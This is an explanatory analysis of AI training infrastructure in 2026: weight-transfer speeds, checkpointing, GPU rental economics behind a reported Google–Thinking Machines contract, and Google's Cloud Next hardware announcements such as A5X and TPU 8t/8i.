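If a lab sends out new weights after every 16 updates instead of every 4, it has to make each update about a quarter as large. Above the limit, the model's scores improved for a while and then suddenly collapsed. A smaller learning rate could only delay the collapse. Halving it roughly doubled the number of updates before the scores collapsed, so a long period of rising scores did not prove that a run was safe.

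The experiment used small models, mostly with 1 billion or 3 billion weights, and left out corrections that large labs use. The constant will differ from model to model. But the result gives a lab a good reason to want fast weight transfers, because a lab that can send the weights after every update can train in larger steps.

### How long a weight transfer takes

Inkling, Thinking Machines' own model, has 975 billion weights. At two bytes each, they come to 1.95 terabytes. If one A4X Max rack sends them to another and uses all its outside links, the ideal time is

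1.95 terabytes ÷ 7.2 terabytes a second = 0.27 seconds.

The training and generating GPUs for such a model would probably be in different racks. Yao and He count 16 bytes per weight for a common training method, including the gradient and running averages. At that rate, 975 billion weights take up 15.6 terabytes, more than three quarters of a rack's GPU memory, before the GPUs store any of the text they are working on.

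The table shows the ideal time over slower links. The last column is for a LoRA add-on with 1 per cent as many numbers as the model, which is roughly the proportion for a rank-32 add-on to Llama 3.1 8B. An add-on for Inkling could be larger or smaller.

| Link | Terabits a second | Full model, 1.95 terabytes | Add-on, 19.5 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A4X Max rack | 57.6 | 0.27 seconds | 0.003 seconds |
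| One older A4X rack | 28.8 | 0.54 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| One A4X Max machine | 3.2 | 4.9 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| One ConnectX-8 card | 0.8 | 19.5 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| A 100-gigabit connection | 0.1 | 156 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

With LoRA, the generating GPUs already have the main model and need only the new add-on, which even a modest connection can deliver in a second or two. Tinker's customers therefore gain little from the fastest links between racks, at least for sending weights. The lab needs those links when it trains all the weights of one of its own models. Sending all the weights between two cloud providers over a 100-gigabit connection would take more than two and a half minutes each time.

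The calculation becomes more complicated when many machines need the weights. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *WeightBridge*, give a formula for the shortest possible time:

T = the larger of M / B and m / b

M is the size of the model, and B is the total speed at which the training machines can send data. For each receiving machine, m is the amount of data it needs and b is the speed at which it can receive it. The slowest receiver determines the result. Suppose one rack trains the model and four other racks generate output, each with a full copy of the model. If the training rack sends a full copy to each of the four, it needs 4 × 0.27 seconds, or about 1.1 seconds. If it sends each one a different quarter and the four then exchange quarters, the ideal time is again 0.27 seconds.

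Real transfers take longer, mainly because the two groups of GPUs store the same model differently. They divide it among different numbers of chips, arrange the tables in different ways and sometimes use different precision, so a transfer also involves gathering, converting and reassembling the weights. Jiang and colleagues, who developed their system at Meta, tested it on a 2.05-terabyte model with 512 H100 GPUs, and the transfer took 2.12 times the ideal time. With the same overhead, the 0.27 seconds for Inkling would become about 0.57.

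In *fabric-lib*, Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent a model with a trillion weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 generating GPUs in 1.2 seconds. They say comparable systems had needed 10 to 100 seconds. Many of those systems collected all the weights on one GPU before sending them out, so a single network card limited the transfer speed. In the new system, every training GPU sends its share directly. On the GPU they measured, putting the weights together took 0.52 seconds and waiting for other GPUs took 0.36. Copying and converting the weights and starting the transfers took most of the rest. The remaining 0.04 seconds or so included the part of the network transfer that the system could not overlap with other work.

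Yao and He's run was much less efficient. The network needed about 0.7 seconds to deliver the 260 gigabytes of weights to each of three generating machines, but the updates took 15 to 18 seconds in their measurements and 18.6 on average in the live run. That average was only 1.4 per cent of the 22-minute cycle, but it would have been almost a third of a one-minute cycle. In one production workload at Meta, GPUs spent up to 27 per cent of the total time idle during weight transfers.

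A lab can also hide the delay by continuing to train while the weights are being sent. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which the training GPUs continue with their next update during the transfer. The generating GPUs clear their KV caches when new weights arrive, so they never combine stored results from two versions of the model.

Google Cloud credits its Jupiter network with "near-instantaneous weight transfers" for Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning. The network is fast enough to transfer the weights in well under a second, but the published measurements show that a lab with poor transfer software could still wait 20 seconds or more on the same network. Google has not said how long the lab's transfers take, so it is hard to tell how much of their speed is due to the network and how much to the lab's engineers.

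### The claim of doubled speed

Google says the lab's training and serving speed doubled compared with "prior generation GPUs", but its announcement does not name those GPUs. The claim means something quite different depending on whether they were GB200s, from an earlier version of the rented machines' generation, or H100s, from the generation before.

A doubling over the GB200 would be surprising. NVIDIA lists the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds for the GB200 and GB300 racks, and a 4-bit speed 1.5 times higher for the GB300. The GB300 also has 1.5 times as much memory per GPU and, in Google's machines, twice the bandwidth between racks. In its documentation, Google expects the GB300 to be only 20 to 40 per cent faster than the GB200 when running large models at 4 bits.

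The faster network alone could not double the speed of training at 8 or 16 bits. If the older machines spend a share n of their time waiting for the network, and the new ones halve that wait, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − n/2)

If the older machines spend 30 per cent of their time waiting for the network, the speed-up is 1.18. It would reach 2 only if they spent all their time waiting.

Memory could make a larger difference, especially for serving. Suppose a model's weights take up 100 gigabytes on each GPU. A GB200 with 186 gigabytes has 86 left for KV caches, while a GB300 with 279 has 179, a little more than twice as much. If memory is the limit, the newer GPU can work on about twice as many texts at once. Nvidia also says that Blackwell Ultra handles attention twice as fast as Blackwell. The GB300 could therefore perform twice as well as the GB200 for some models with very long texts, but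 it would be unusual for both training and serving to improve by that much.

A doubling over the H100, however, would be less than Google has promised. Lohmeyer claimed a fourfold gain in training and serving over Google's H100 machines. Google had already claimed the same gain for training on the GB200, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google launches A4X VMs powered by Nvidia GB200 NVL72*. If both claims are right, the two newer systems train at about the same speed, as their equal 8-bit and 16-bit ratings suggest.

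The gap between the lab's twofold gain and the fourfold gain Google had advertised may also come from comparing machines rather than GPUs. Google's largest H100 machines have eight GPUs, while an A4X Max machine has four, so a doubling per machine would be a fourfold gain per GPU. However, the words "prior generation GPUs" suggest that the lab compared GPUs. The lab may also have run software that it had not yet adapted to the new machines.

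The baseline seems more likely to be an H100 or a similar GPU, which would explain a doubling without special circumstances. Either way, the result comes from the lab's own work, which makes it more useful than a maximum speed on a specification sheet. But Google did not say which model the lab ran, at what precision, on how many GPUs or with what software. Standard tests such as MLPerf avoid most of these problems because companies run the same models under common rules, but Google cited no such result for the lab's machines.

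The claim also leaves out the price. If a machine is twice as fast and costs twice as much per hour, the lab finishes sooner but pays the same for the work. Faster GPUs also don't speed up every part of reinforcement learning. In Yao and He's run, about 69 per cent of the rollouts in progress were generating text, and the rest were waiting for commands to run in their sandboxes. Doubling the GPUs' generation speed without speeding up the sandboxes would have made each rollout finish only about 1.5 times as fast.

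### Failed and slow machines

A large training run can last for weeks, and some of the machines will break down in that time. If each GPU and its share of the equipment fails on average once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, a cluster of 10,000 will have a failure about every five hours.

The effect of a failure depends on which machine fails. Groups of generating GPUs can work independently, so if one group fails, the lab loses that group's unfinished rollouts and the other groups continue. The training GPUs depend on each other for every update, so one failure can stop them all. Training then has to resume from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and everything else needed to continue.

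Frequent checkpoints cost time, but rare ones mean more lost work. With C for the time it takes to save a checkpoint, T for the time between checkpoints and F for the average time between failures, the lost share of time is roughly

C/T + T/(2F)

because a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. The best interval is √(2CF). Yao and He's main checkpoint was 923 gigabytes and took about 70 seconds to save. With that delay and a failure every five hours, a lab should save about every 26 minutes, and would lose nearly 9 per cent of its time. Yao and He saved only about every five and a half hours, which is reasonable for 32 GPUs, since by the same assumption one of them would fail only about every two months.

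The formula leaves out the time it takes to find the broken machine, replace it and restart. If the cluster runs for five hours between failures and engineers take an hour to do this, it is idle 17 per cent of the time. If software does it in five minutes, the figure is less than 2 per cent.

This is the main purpose of Cluster Director, Google's software for managing large groups of machines. According to Lohmeyer, it monitors the GPUs, NVLink and the data-centre network, lets customers report faulty machines and offers "in-job recovery", which presumably means that a training job can resume without queuing again. Customers of Google Kubernetes Engine, including Thinking Machines, can use several of these functions within that service.

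Cluster Director also checks for stragglers, machines that still work but have become slow. A straggler can do more damage than a broken machine because it may go unnoticed. Suppose one machine out of 1,000 runs at 70 per cent of its normal speed, perhaps because it is overheating. If the others must wait for it at every step, the whole job takes 43 per cent longer. Removing the machine would reduce the lab's capacity by only 0.1 per cent.

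When a job starts, Cluster Director chooses machines based on how they are wired together, so that GPUs that exchange a lot of data can share a rack. Location also matters when a machine fails, because a replacement in a distant rack would keep the job running but might slow it down.

Google also has to stop machines for planned maintenance. According to its documentation, A4X Max machines typically run at least 90 days between stops, and Google promises 90 days' notice. Data on the local disks survives the shutdown, so a lab can keep checkpoints there through planned maintenance. A breakdown is more dangerous because the checkpoints are lost if the machine has to be replaced. Yao and He accepted that risk because saving to a local disk was faster. On a cluster with a failure every few hours, a lab would want a second copy elsewhere, such as in Cloud Storage.

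## How much computing a few billion dollars buys

Even a value as vague as the reported "single-digit billions" limits how many machines Thinking Machines can be renting from Google. The number depends on the price and the length of the contract:

number of GPUs = contract value ÷ (price per GPU-hour × hours in the term)

Suppose the lab pays $3 billion over three years, all of it to rent GPUs at $5 per GPU per hour. Three years have 26,280 hours, so each GPU costs $131,400, and $3 billion rents about 22,800 GPUs, or about 317 racks of 72. If each rack draws 140 kilowatts, the total would be about 44 megawatts.

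Neither company has confirmed any of these inputs, but figures published in 2026 provide a check on the power and the price.

### Checking the power and the price

The 72 GPUs in a rack can draw about 100 kilowatts, and the processors and network equipment add to that. A site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, gives a rough idea of the total. Epoch AI puts the power of the site's computing equipment at 824 megawatts and its capacity at that of 1.019 million H100s, which comes to 0.81 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. In 16-bit calculations, one Blackwell GPU is about as fast as 2.5 H100s. If the site has only Blackwell GPUs, each accounts for about 2 kilowatts, and a rack of 72 for about 146. The 317 racks would then draw about 46 megawatts, not counting cooling.

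The price is harder to check, because Google does not publish one for A4X Max. The price tracker CloudPrice's *a4x-maxgpu-4g-metal* lists the machine without a price. The best substitute is the market rate at the time. In the last week of April, the B200, a slightly older Blackwell GPU, rented for $4.95 an hour on an index from the data company Ornn, according to the venture investor Tunguz. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the B300, the type of GPU in the lab's racks, cost about 14 per cent more than the B200 in late November. If the gap was the same in April, the B300 cost about $5.60 an hour, so $5 is a reasonable guess for a large customer.

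The low price is $3 per GPU-hour, about the least Google could charge without losing money. Owning a GB300 rack costs $2.60 to $2.90 for each GPU-hour in use, according to an estimate cited by the AI consultancy IntuitionLabs. The high price is $10.50, which CoreWeave listed for the older GB200 in August, according to Spheron, a company that also rents out GPUs. The table applies both prices to a three-year contract, at 146 kilowatts per rack.

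| Contract value | Price per GPU-hour | GPUs | Racks | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $3.00 | 12,700 | 176 | 26 |
| $1 billion | $10.50 | 3,600 | 50 | 7 |
| $3 billion | $3.00 | 38,100 | 528 | 77 |
| $3 billion | $10.50 | 10,900 | 151 | 22 |
| $9 billion | $3.00 | 114,200 | 1,585 | 231 |
| $9 billion | $10.50 | 32,600 | 453 | 66 |

### Why large contracts cost less than list prices

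List prices can be several times what large customers pay. Google listed H100s at about $11.06 per GPU-hour in July 2026, while some small clouds charged less than $1.50, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). *The Great GPU Shortage*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one-year H100 contracts cost about $2.35 per GPU-hour that spring (Nishball, Nanos and colleagues, 2026).

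Much of the difference comes from idle time. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that a GB300 rack costs about $5.7 million to install and $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run. Over five years, that is about $7.3 million for 3.15 million GPU-hours. A provider that is paid for every hour breaks even at about $2.30 per GPU-hour, but one whose GPUs are idle half the time needs about $4.60. A customer with a take-or-pay contract pays for the idle hours, so the provider can charge less per hour.

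Google's discounts for three-year commitments follow the same pattern. Even a one-year commitment cuts the hourly price of the V100, a GPU from 2017, from $2.48 to $1.56, according to Google Cloud's *GPU pricing*.

A GPU shortage can eliminate the discount for long contracts. Two weeks before the Thinking Machines announcement, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that long contracts were not necessarily cheaper than renting by the hour. The data company Silicon Data had found that some customers were paying more than the current rate to secure GPUs for later. Thinking Machines needed computing capacity quickly, so it may not have been able to bargain hard.

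### Which unknowns matter most

The contract value makes the largest difference, since $9 billion buys nine times as much computing as $1 billion. The price comes next, since the same money buys 3.5 times as much at $3 as at $10.50.

The length of the contract changes the number of GPUs but not the total amount of computing. At $5 per GPU-hour, $3 billion buys 600 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 34,200 GPUs continuously for two years or 13,700 for five. A short contract is better for a lab that wants to train one large model soon, while a long one suits a continuous service like Tinker.

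Storage and other services probably matter less. If they took 10 per cent of the $3 billion, the lab could rent about 20,500 GPUs, and if they took 30 per cent, about 16,000. Google normally bills for disks and network traffic separately, and GMI Cloud's *Google Cloud GPU Cost Explained* (2026) says the standard discounts cover only the computing. If a customer pays $10 for GPUs and $1 for everything else, a discount that cuts the GPU bill to $4.50 raises the other items from 9 to 18 per cent of the total. However, GMI Cloud competes with Google, and a customer spending billions can presumably negotiate the whole bill.

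### Comparison with a gigawatt and with larger labs

The $3 billion example comes to 46 megawatts, less than 5 per cent of the one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems that Thinking Machines agreed in March to deploy. Even $9 billion at the lowest price would rent less than a quarter of a gigawatt. The gap in computing power is probably wider than the gap in megawatts, because the newer Vera Rubin chips do more work per watt. Renting a full gigawatt of GB300 racks for three years at $5 per GPU-hour would cost about $65 billion, more than the roughly $50 billion that industry executives say it costs to build a gigawatt of capacity.

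The largest AI sites are also far bigger than the $3 billion example. The table compares that example with Epoch AI's estimates for five of the sites. The power figures cover only computing equipment.

| Site | Megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 |
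| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 |
| Thinking Machines, $3 billion example | 46 | 57,000 |

The estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, gives Colossus 2 only 946 megawatts, which would put it behind New Carlisle. But no plausible correction would bring Thinking Machines close to these sites. It would have about an eighteenth of Abilene's capacity at $3 billion, and a little over a quarter at $9 billion and the lowest price.

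A large lab also has more than one site. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power figures that the company has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total, 30 times as many as in the $3 billion example. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all their hardware, so the difference comes from how much they can spend.

### What such a cluster can train

GPUs rarely reach their rated speed in training. Assuming they run at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, 22,800 GB300 GPUs would do about 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day. They could train the 100-billion-weight model from the first section's example on its 10 trillion tokens in about three days.

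*Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's data, gives estimates of the computation used to train well-known models. GPT-5 took about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which the cluster could do in about a month. GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁶, or nearly seven months on the cluster, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or more than eight months. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut these times by up to half. All three models date from 2025, and the leading labs have presumably used more computation since.

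Thinking Machines could therefore train a large model of its own with such a contract, if enough of the racks are at one site. It could not easily match the biggest training runs, because one of them would take up the whole cluster for months and leave nothing for Tinker or for experiments. The cluster has ample room for the many smaller runs that a lab usually needs before it knows how to set up a large one. It could simultaneously hold about 700 copies of the 32-GPU reinforcement-learning run that Yao and He described.

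### GPU prices and supply during 2026

Thinking Machines signed the deal during a GPU shortage. According to Nishball and colleagues, the price of one-year H100 contracts had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March, and customers had already booked the new Blackwell capacity due through the third quarter. They attributed the demand to coding tools such as Claude Code, open-weight models and systems that use several AI agents. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes some customers trying to rent B200s from Amazon at $14 an hour. On Ornn's index, the B200 price had risen from $2.31 in early March to $4.95. Tunguz noticed that jumps in this price coincided with the release of major models, though this does not prove that the releases caused them.

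Rental prices kept rising into the autumn. In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that B300 rents had risen more than 60 per cent since the chip's launch. 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reported that some customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, at up to twice the original price.

Meanwhile, the price customers paid per token had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May. Kress argued that cheaper tokens had increased use so much that demand for GPUs grew. OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, was handling 35 times as many tokens as a year earlier. But Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that growth in spending on AI slowed sharply even as use surged. If the price per token halves, a lab that rents GPUs has to sell twice as many tokens to cover the same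 rent.

The first clear signs of cooling came in late November. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its large customers already paid. Anthropic decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older type of GPU. On Ornn's index, the B300's price was 24 per cent below its mid-October peak, and the B200's was about 9 per cent below its early-November peak.

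New American rules may also have freed some capacity by barring Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres. InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026) reported on 5 December that the head of one cloud company estimated about a gigawatt might return to the market, which he thought was too little to cause a glut. New chips will add more supply than that. In June, JPMorgan expected shipments of new AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

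### Whether the contract looks cheap in December

How much computing a few billion dollars buys depends partly on which price index is used. In early December, renting a B200 cost $8.92 an hour according to Ornn and $6.62 according to SemiAnalysis. Ornn tracks actual rental deals, while SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices from many providers and marketplaces, combined with surveys of contract prices. Both indexes had risen over the previous three months, Ornn's by 40 per cent and SemiAnalysis' by 20 per cent.

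If Thinking Machines fixed its price at about $5 in April, the contract looks cheap, because renting 22,800 B200s at Ornn's December price would cost about $2.1 million a day more than the lab pays for its newer GPUs. If the lab agreed to $10.50, it pays about as much as new customers do and has gained little except early delivery.

A three-year contract could still turn out to be expensive if prices fall far enough. Suppose the market price averaged $7 per GPU-hour between April and early December, so a lab paying $5 saved $2 on each one. Over the whole contract, it would then pay more than the market price only if that price averaged less than about $4.50 for the remaining 28 months. That is possible if supply grows as fast as JPMorgan expects. But SpaceX is asking about $5 an hour, from early 2027, for the H200s that Anthropic gave up, and the H200 is much slower than the chips Thinking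 Machines rents.

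## What else Google and Nvidia announced at Cloud Next 2026

Thinking Machines rented GB300 racks just as Google was announcing their successors, built on Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin, at its conference in Las Vegas. Google also announced two new TPUs, a network that can link either TPUs or Nvidia chips, and faster storage. Nearly all the figures come from Google and Nvidia, and the cluster sizes are the largest the designs allow, not the sizes of clusters Google had installed.

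### A5X, the successor to the lab's machines

A5X is Google's name for the servers it rents out on Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. These racks have 72 GPUs, like the GB300 racks, but their internal NVLink connections carry 260 terabytes a second, according to NVIDIA, or twice as much as the GB300's. Their ConnectX-9 network cards are also twice as fast, at 1.6 terabits a second.

Google says it can join up to 80,000 of these GPUs in one data centre and up to 960,000 across several. The 80,000 GPUs would fill about 1,100 racks, and 960,000 would make 12 such clusters. Those 960,000 GPUs would draw about 1.9 gigawatts before cooling if each used 2 kilowatts, the figure estimated for Blackwell GPUs from OpenAI's Abilene site. Rubin GPUs probably need more. The 1.9 gigawatts alone exceeds the power of any site on Epoch AI's list. In October, Компьютерное Обозрение's *Google Cloud та NVIDIA оголосили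 про загальну доступність інфраструктури* (2026) still described the 960,000 GPUs as a plan.

NVIDIA also claims that the new racks cut the cost of inference per token by up to ten times and produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt. In April it gave the baseline only as "the prior generation". In July it named the GB200 rack, not the GB300 that Thinking Machines rents. Google expects the GB300 to be 20 to 40 per cent faster than the GB200 on large models at 4-bit precision, so a tenfold gain over the GB200 would be a gain of seven or eight times over the GB300.

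The two claims are connected. Over any given period,

cost per token = cost per megawatt ÷ tokens per megawatt

so the cost falls tenfold only if a megawatt of the new machines costs no more than a megawatt of the old ones. It probably costs more. Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt started from GB200 racks, while a gigawatt of Vera Rubin seems likely to cost at least $50 billion. With those figures, ten times as many tokens per megawatt would make each token about seven times cheaper. A customer's saving also depends on what Google charges, and during a shortage Google has little reason to pass all of it on.

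### Why training and serving call for different chips

Google split its eighth TPU generation into two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference and reinforcement learning. Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google has to guess customers' needs years ahead and had expected demand for inference to rise.

In training, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. It reads a weight from memory and uses it for all of them, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. When a model generates text, the chip has to read the weights again for every new token, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory.

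Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give the main specifications:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 4 bits, operations a second | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion |
| Main memory | 216 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Memory speed | 6.5 terabytes a second | 8.6 terabytes a second |
| On-chip memory | 128 megabytes | 384 megabytes |
| Network between chips | 3D torus | Boardfly |

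These numbers show how many tokens each chip must process together to keep its arithmetic units busy. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations per token, so every byte the chip reads provides four operations of work per token:

tokens needed = operations a second ÷ (4 × bytes read a second)

The result is about 480 tokens for TPU 8t and 290 for TPU 8i. A service that has to answer quickly often can't wait to collect 480 texts to process together, and in those cases some of TPU 8t's extra computing capacity goes unused. The formula leaves out the KV caches, which store results for earlier tokens. Reading them uses additional memory bandwidth, which makes TPU 8i's faster memory even more useful.

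The on-chip memory is much faster than the main memory but far smaller. Vahdat and Lohmeyer say that TPU 8i can hold "massive KV Caches entirely on silicon". Whether a cache fits depends heavily on the model. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 131 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, so 384 megabytes would hold some 2,900 tokens. A typical rollout in Yao and He's run had 29,000 tokens and, at that rate, would fill the on-chip memory of ten chips. Many newer models need less cache per token, and a large service can spread its caches over hundreds of chips, but most of the data will still be in main memory.

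### Shorter paths between chips

The two chips also differ in how Google wires them together. TPU 8t keeps the torus, a grid in which every row closes into a ring. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the farthest chip is halfway round each ring, so a message needs

4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops.

This suits training, in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. Many large models, however, are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Because the experts are on different chips, any chip may have to send data to any other.

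Google therefore designed a network called Boardfly for TPU 8i. Four chips form a ring on a board, eight directly linked boards form a group, and up to 36 groups form a pod. A pod has up to 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. Messages between chips take at most seven hops. TPU 8i also has a separate circuit that combines results from the chip's cores, which Google says reduces the delay in that step by up to a factor of five.

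Tests on Ironwood, the previous TPU, show how much such small delays matter. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that Google's engineers saved about 80 microseconds per layer by merging two short exchanges between chips into one. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers that need this exchange, so the change saves about 4.6 milliseconds for every round of new tokens. For comparison, a user who receives 100 tokens a second gets one every 10 milliseconds.

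A drawback of using different chips for training and serving is that one type may sit idle when a lab needs more of the other. With a single type, the lab can train at night and serve customers during the day on the same machines. Vahdat says both TPUs can run either kind of work, which reduces the problem, though each would be less efficient at the work the other is designed for.

The split may also help Google with its suppliers. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, Broadcom reportedly helped design TPU 8t, while the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek is reportedly leading on TPU 8i. With two partners, Google has a better chance of reducing the supplier margins that Jensen Huang put at about 65 per cent.

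### What the TPU figures mean

A full TPU 8t system, which Google calls a superpod, has 9,600 chips and two petabytes of shared memory. Google says it runs at 121 exaflops, or 121 quintillion operations a second, nearly three times the speed of the previous generation, Ironwood. That total is the chip's peak speed at 4 bits multiplied by 9,600. Ironwood has no 4-bit arithmetic, so the figure for an Ironwood pod, about 42 exaflops, is its speed at 8 bits.

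Gupta and Mugazambi say that using 4-bit numbers doubles the speed of TPU 8t's main arithmetic units. At 8 bits, a superpod should therefore reach about 60 exaflops, which is 1.4 times the raw speed of an Ironwood pod rather than the advertised three times. The faster network and storage could still shorten 8-bit training runs. Google claims up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar but doesn't say at what precision.

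The main claim for TPU 8i is that it delivers 80 per cent better inference performance per dollar than Ironwood, which would make the same work cost 44 per cent less. Vahdat and Lohmeyer state the figure without qualification, but Gupta and Mugazambi write "up to 80%" and say the gain appears particularly when large mixture-of-experts models have to respond quickly. The gain would probably be smaller for a service that processes long batches overnight.

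### The Virgo Network and Falcon

Google's new network between racks, Virgo, works with both TPU 8t and A5X and has up to four times the bandwidth of its predecessor. The TPU racks keep a separate connection to Jupiter, Google's existing data-centre network, for storage and other services.

Virgo has only two layers of switches. A message goes from a switch near the sender to one in the upper layer and down to a switch near the receiver. Each additional layer would add delay, but a network with few layers needs switches with many ports. If every switch has k ports, two layers can connect at most

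k² / 2

devices at full speed. That is about 2,000 devices with 64 ports and about 131,000 with 512. Google also divides Virgo into several parallel networks, or planes, with separate control systems. This should allow traffic to continue, more slowly, if one plane fails.

Virgo can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or 14 superpods, in one data centre. Its stated capacity of 47 petabits a second is roughly 350 gigabits a second per chip, a few per cent of the speed of the links inside a superpod. So, as with Nvidia's racks, engineers will want to keep the heaviest traffic within a superpod. Google says a training job can use more than a million TPUs across several sites, but coordinating them requires Google's own software, JAX and Pathways. A lab that works in PyTorch could not simply move its programs to a system of that size.

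Falcon is a transport protocol, a set of rules for how fast a network card sends data and what it does when data is lost. Both matter in training because thousands of GPUs may have to wait for one late message. Google and Nvidia are developing Falcon together through the Open Compute Project, in which companies share designs for data-centre equipment. Vahdat and Lohmeyer write only that A5X will use "a variety of innovative concepts from Falcon", so it may not run the complete protocol. They don't quantify the benefit.

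### Faster storage

Google's Managed Lustre service spreads files across many storage servers so that thousands of machines can read and write them at the same time. It now delivers up to 10 terabytes a second, ten times as much as a year earlier, and holds up to 80 petabytes.

The faster storage mainly helps with checkpoints, the saved copies from which training resumes after a failure. At 16 bytes per weight, a full checkpoint of a model the size of Thinking Machines' Inkling is 15.6 terabytes. Saving it takes about 16 seconds at the old speed and 1.6 at the new one. If a cluster fails every five hours and saves at the interval that wastes the least time, the share of time it loses to saving and repeated work falls from about 4.2 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Reaching the full speed would take 200 A4X Max servers writing at once, because each can exchange only 50 gigabytes a second with storage.

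On TPU 8t, data can also go from storage to the chip's memory without passing through the server's main processor. Google says this and the faster Lustre service together make access to storage ten times as fast as on Ironwood. Google also announced Z4M servers, each with about 180 terabytes of fast local disk, for customers who want to build their own storage systems.

### Gemini on Nvidia chips and a rival to Tinker

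In April, Google began a preview of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, its product for customers such as banks and government agencies that need to keep their data in their own buildings. The preview runs on Nvidia's Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs, so Google depends on Nvidia's chips for part of its own Gemini business as well as for customers like Thinking Machines.

The GPUs use confidential computing, which keeps prompts and fine-tuning data encrypted so even the machines' operators cannot read them. This presumably protects Google too, since the weights of its best models would otherwise be exposed in another company's building. In October, ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026) reported that Google would also offer this protection for whole racks of A4X Max, the type of machine Thinking Machines rents.

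One of the software announcements affects Thinking Machines more directly. Google introduced a managed reinforcement-learning service that competes with Tinker, the lab's main product. The service, built with Nvidia's NeMo RL software, chooses the cluster size, recovers from failures and runs the jobs, which is much the same work that Tinker does for its customers. Customers can use Google's service to adapt open models, according to Nvidia, and Vahdat and Lohmeyer mention adapting Gemini as well. Google announced the service at the same conference as its agreement to supply the lab with more machines.

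### What customers could use by December 2026

In April, Google promised Vera Rubin machines for "later this year". The first A5X was running by 21 July for Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up with early access that was still testing its software. In October, Google and Nvidia announced that A5X would become generally available in November. ServerNews understood this to mean Europe, while Компьютерное Обозрение wrote that Europe would follow later. It is unclear whether Google kept to the November date. Even if it did, general availability only means that any customer can apply for a machine, and there may not be one available.

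Google was close behind its competitors. CoreWeave had Vera Rubin racks in its cloud by 1 October, according to *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026). Amazon made its own generally available on 1 December, as announced in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026).

Google had promised to make TPU 8t and 8i generally available by the end of 2026. As of early December it had not announced a delay, but it is unclear whether customers could already rent the chips freely. The Z4M storage servers became generally available in November, according to *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November* (2026).

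Google had already added two variants, which *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) presented on 9 November. TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips in one package. This doubles the computing power, on-chip memory and memory speed, but increases main memory by only a third, to 384 gigabytes. TPU 8tx combines the training chip with AMD processors and the Boardfly network, for confidential inference and fine-tuning. Google is thus selling its training chip for serving as well, so the two designs are less strictly divided than they seemed in April.

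### Independent measurements

CoreWeave ran the DeepSeek-R1 model on a Vera Rubin rack in July and measured ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as on the older Grace Blackwell racks. This is better evidence than a specification sheet, but it is hardly independent, because Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, worked with it for months to get the rack running and published the result. The test also did not involve A5X or Virgo, and it covered only one model, a mixture of experts, which is a type that benefits especially from fast links between GPUs.

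In September, Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published the first outside measurements of TPU inference, but on Ironwood. They ran a Qwen model with 397 billion weights at 8-bit precision. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost about $0.18 on Ironwood, $0.22 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.28 on the B300. These figures estimate the cost of owning and running the chips, not renting them. Engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning the TPU software, starting with this model.

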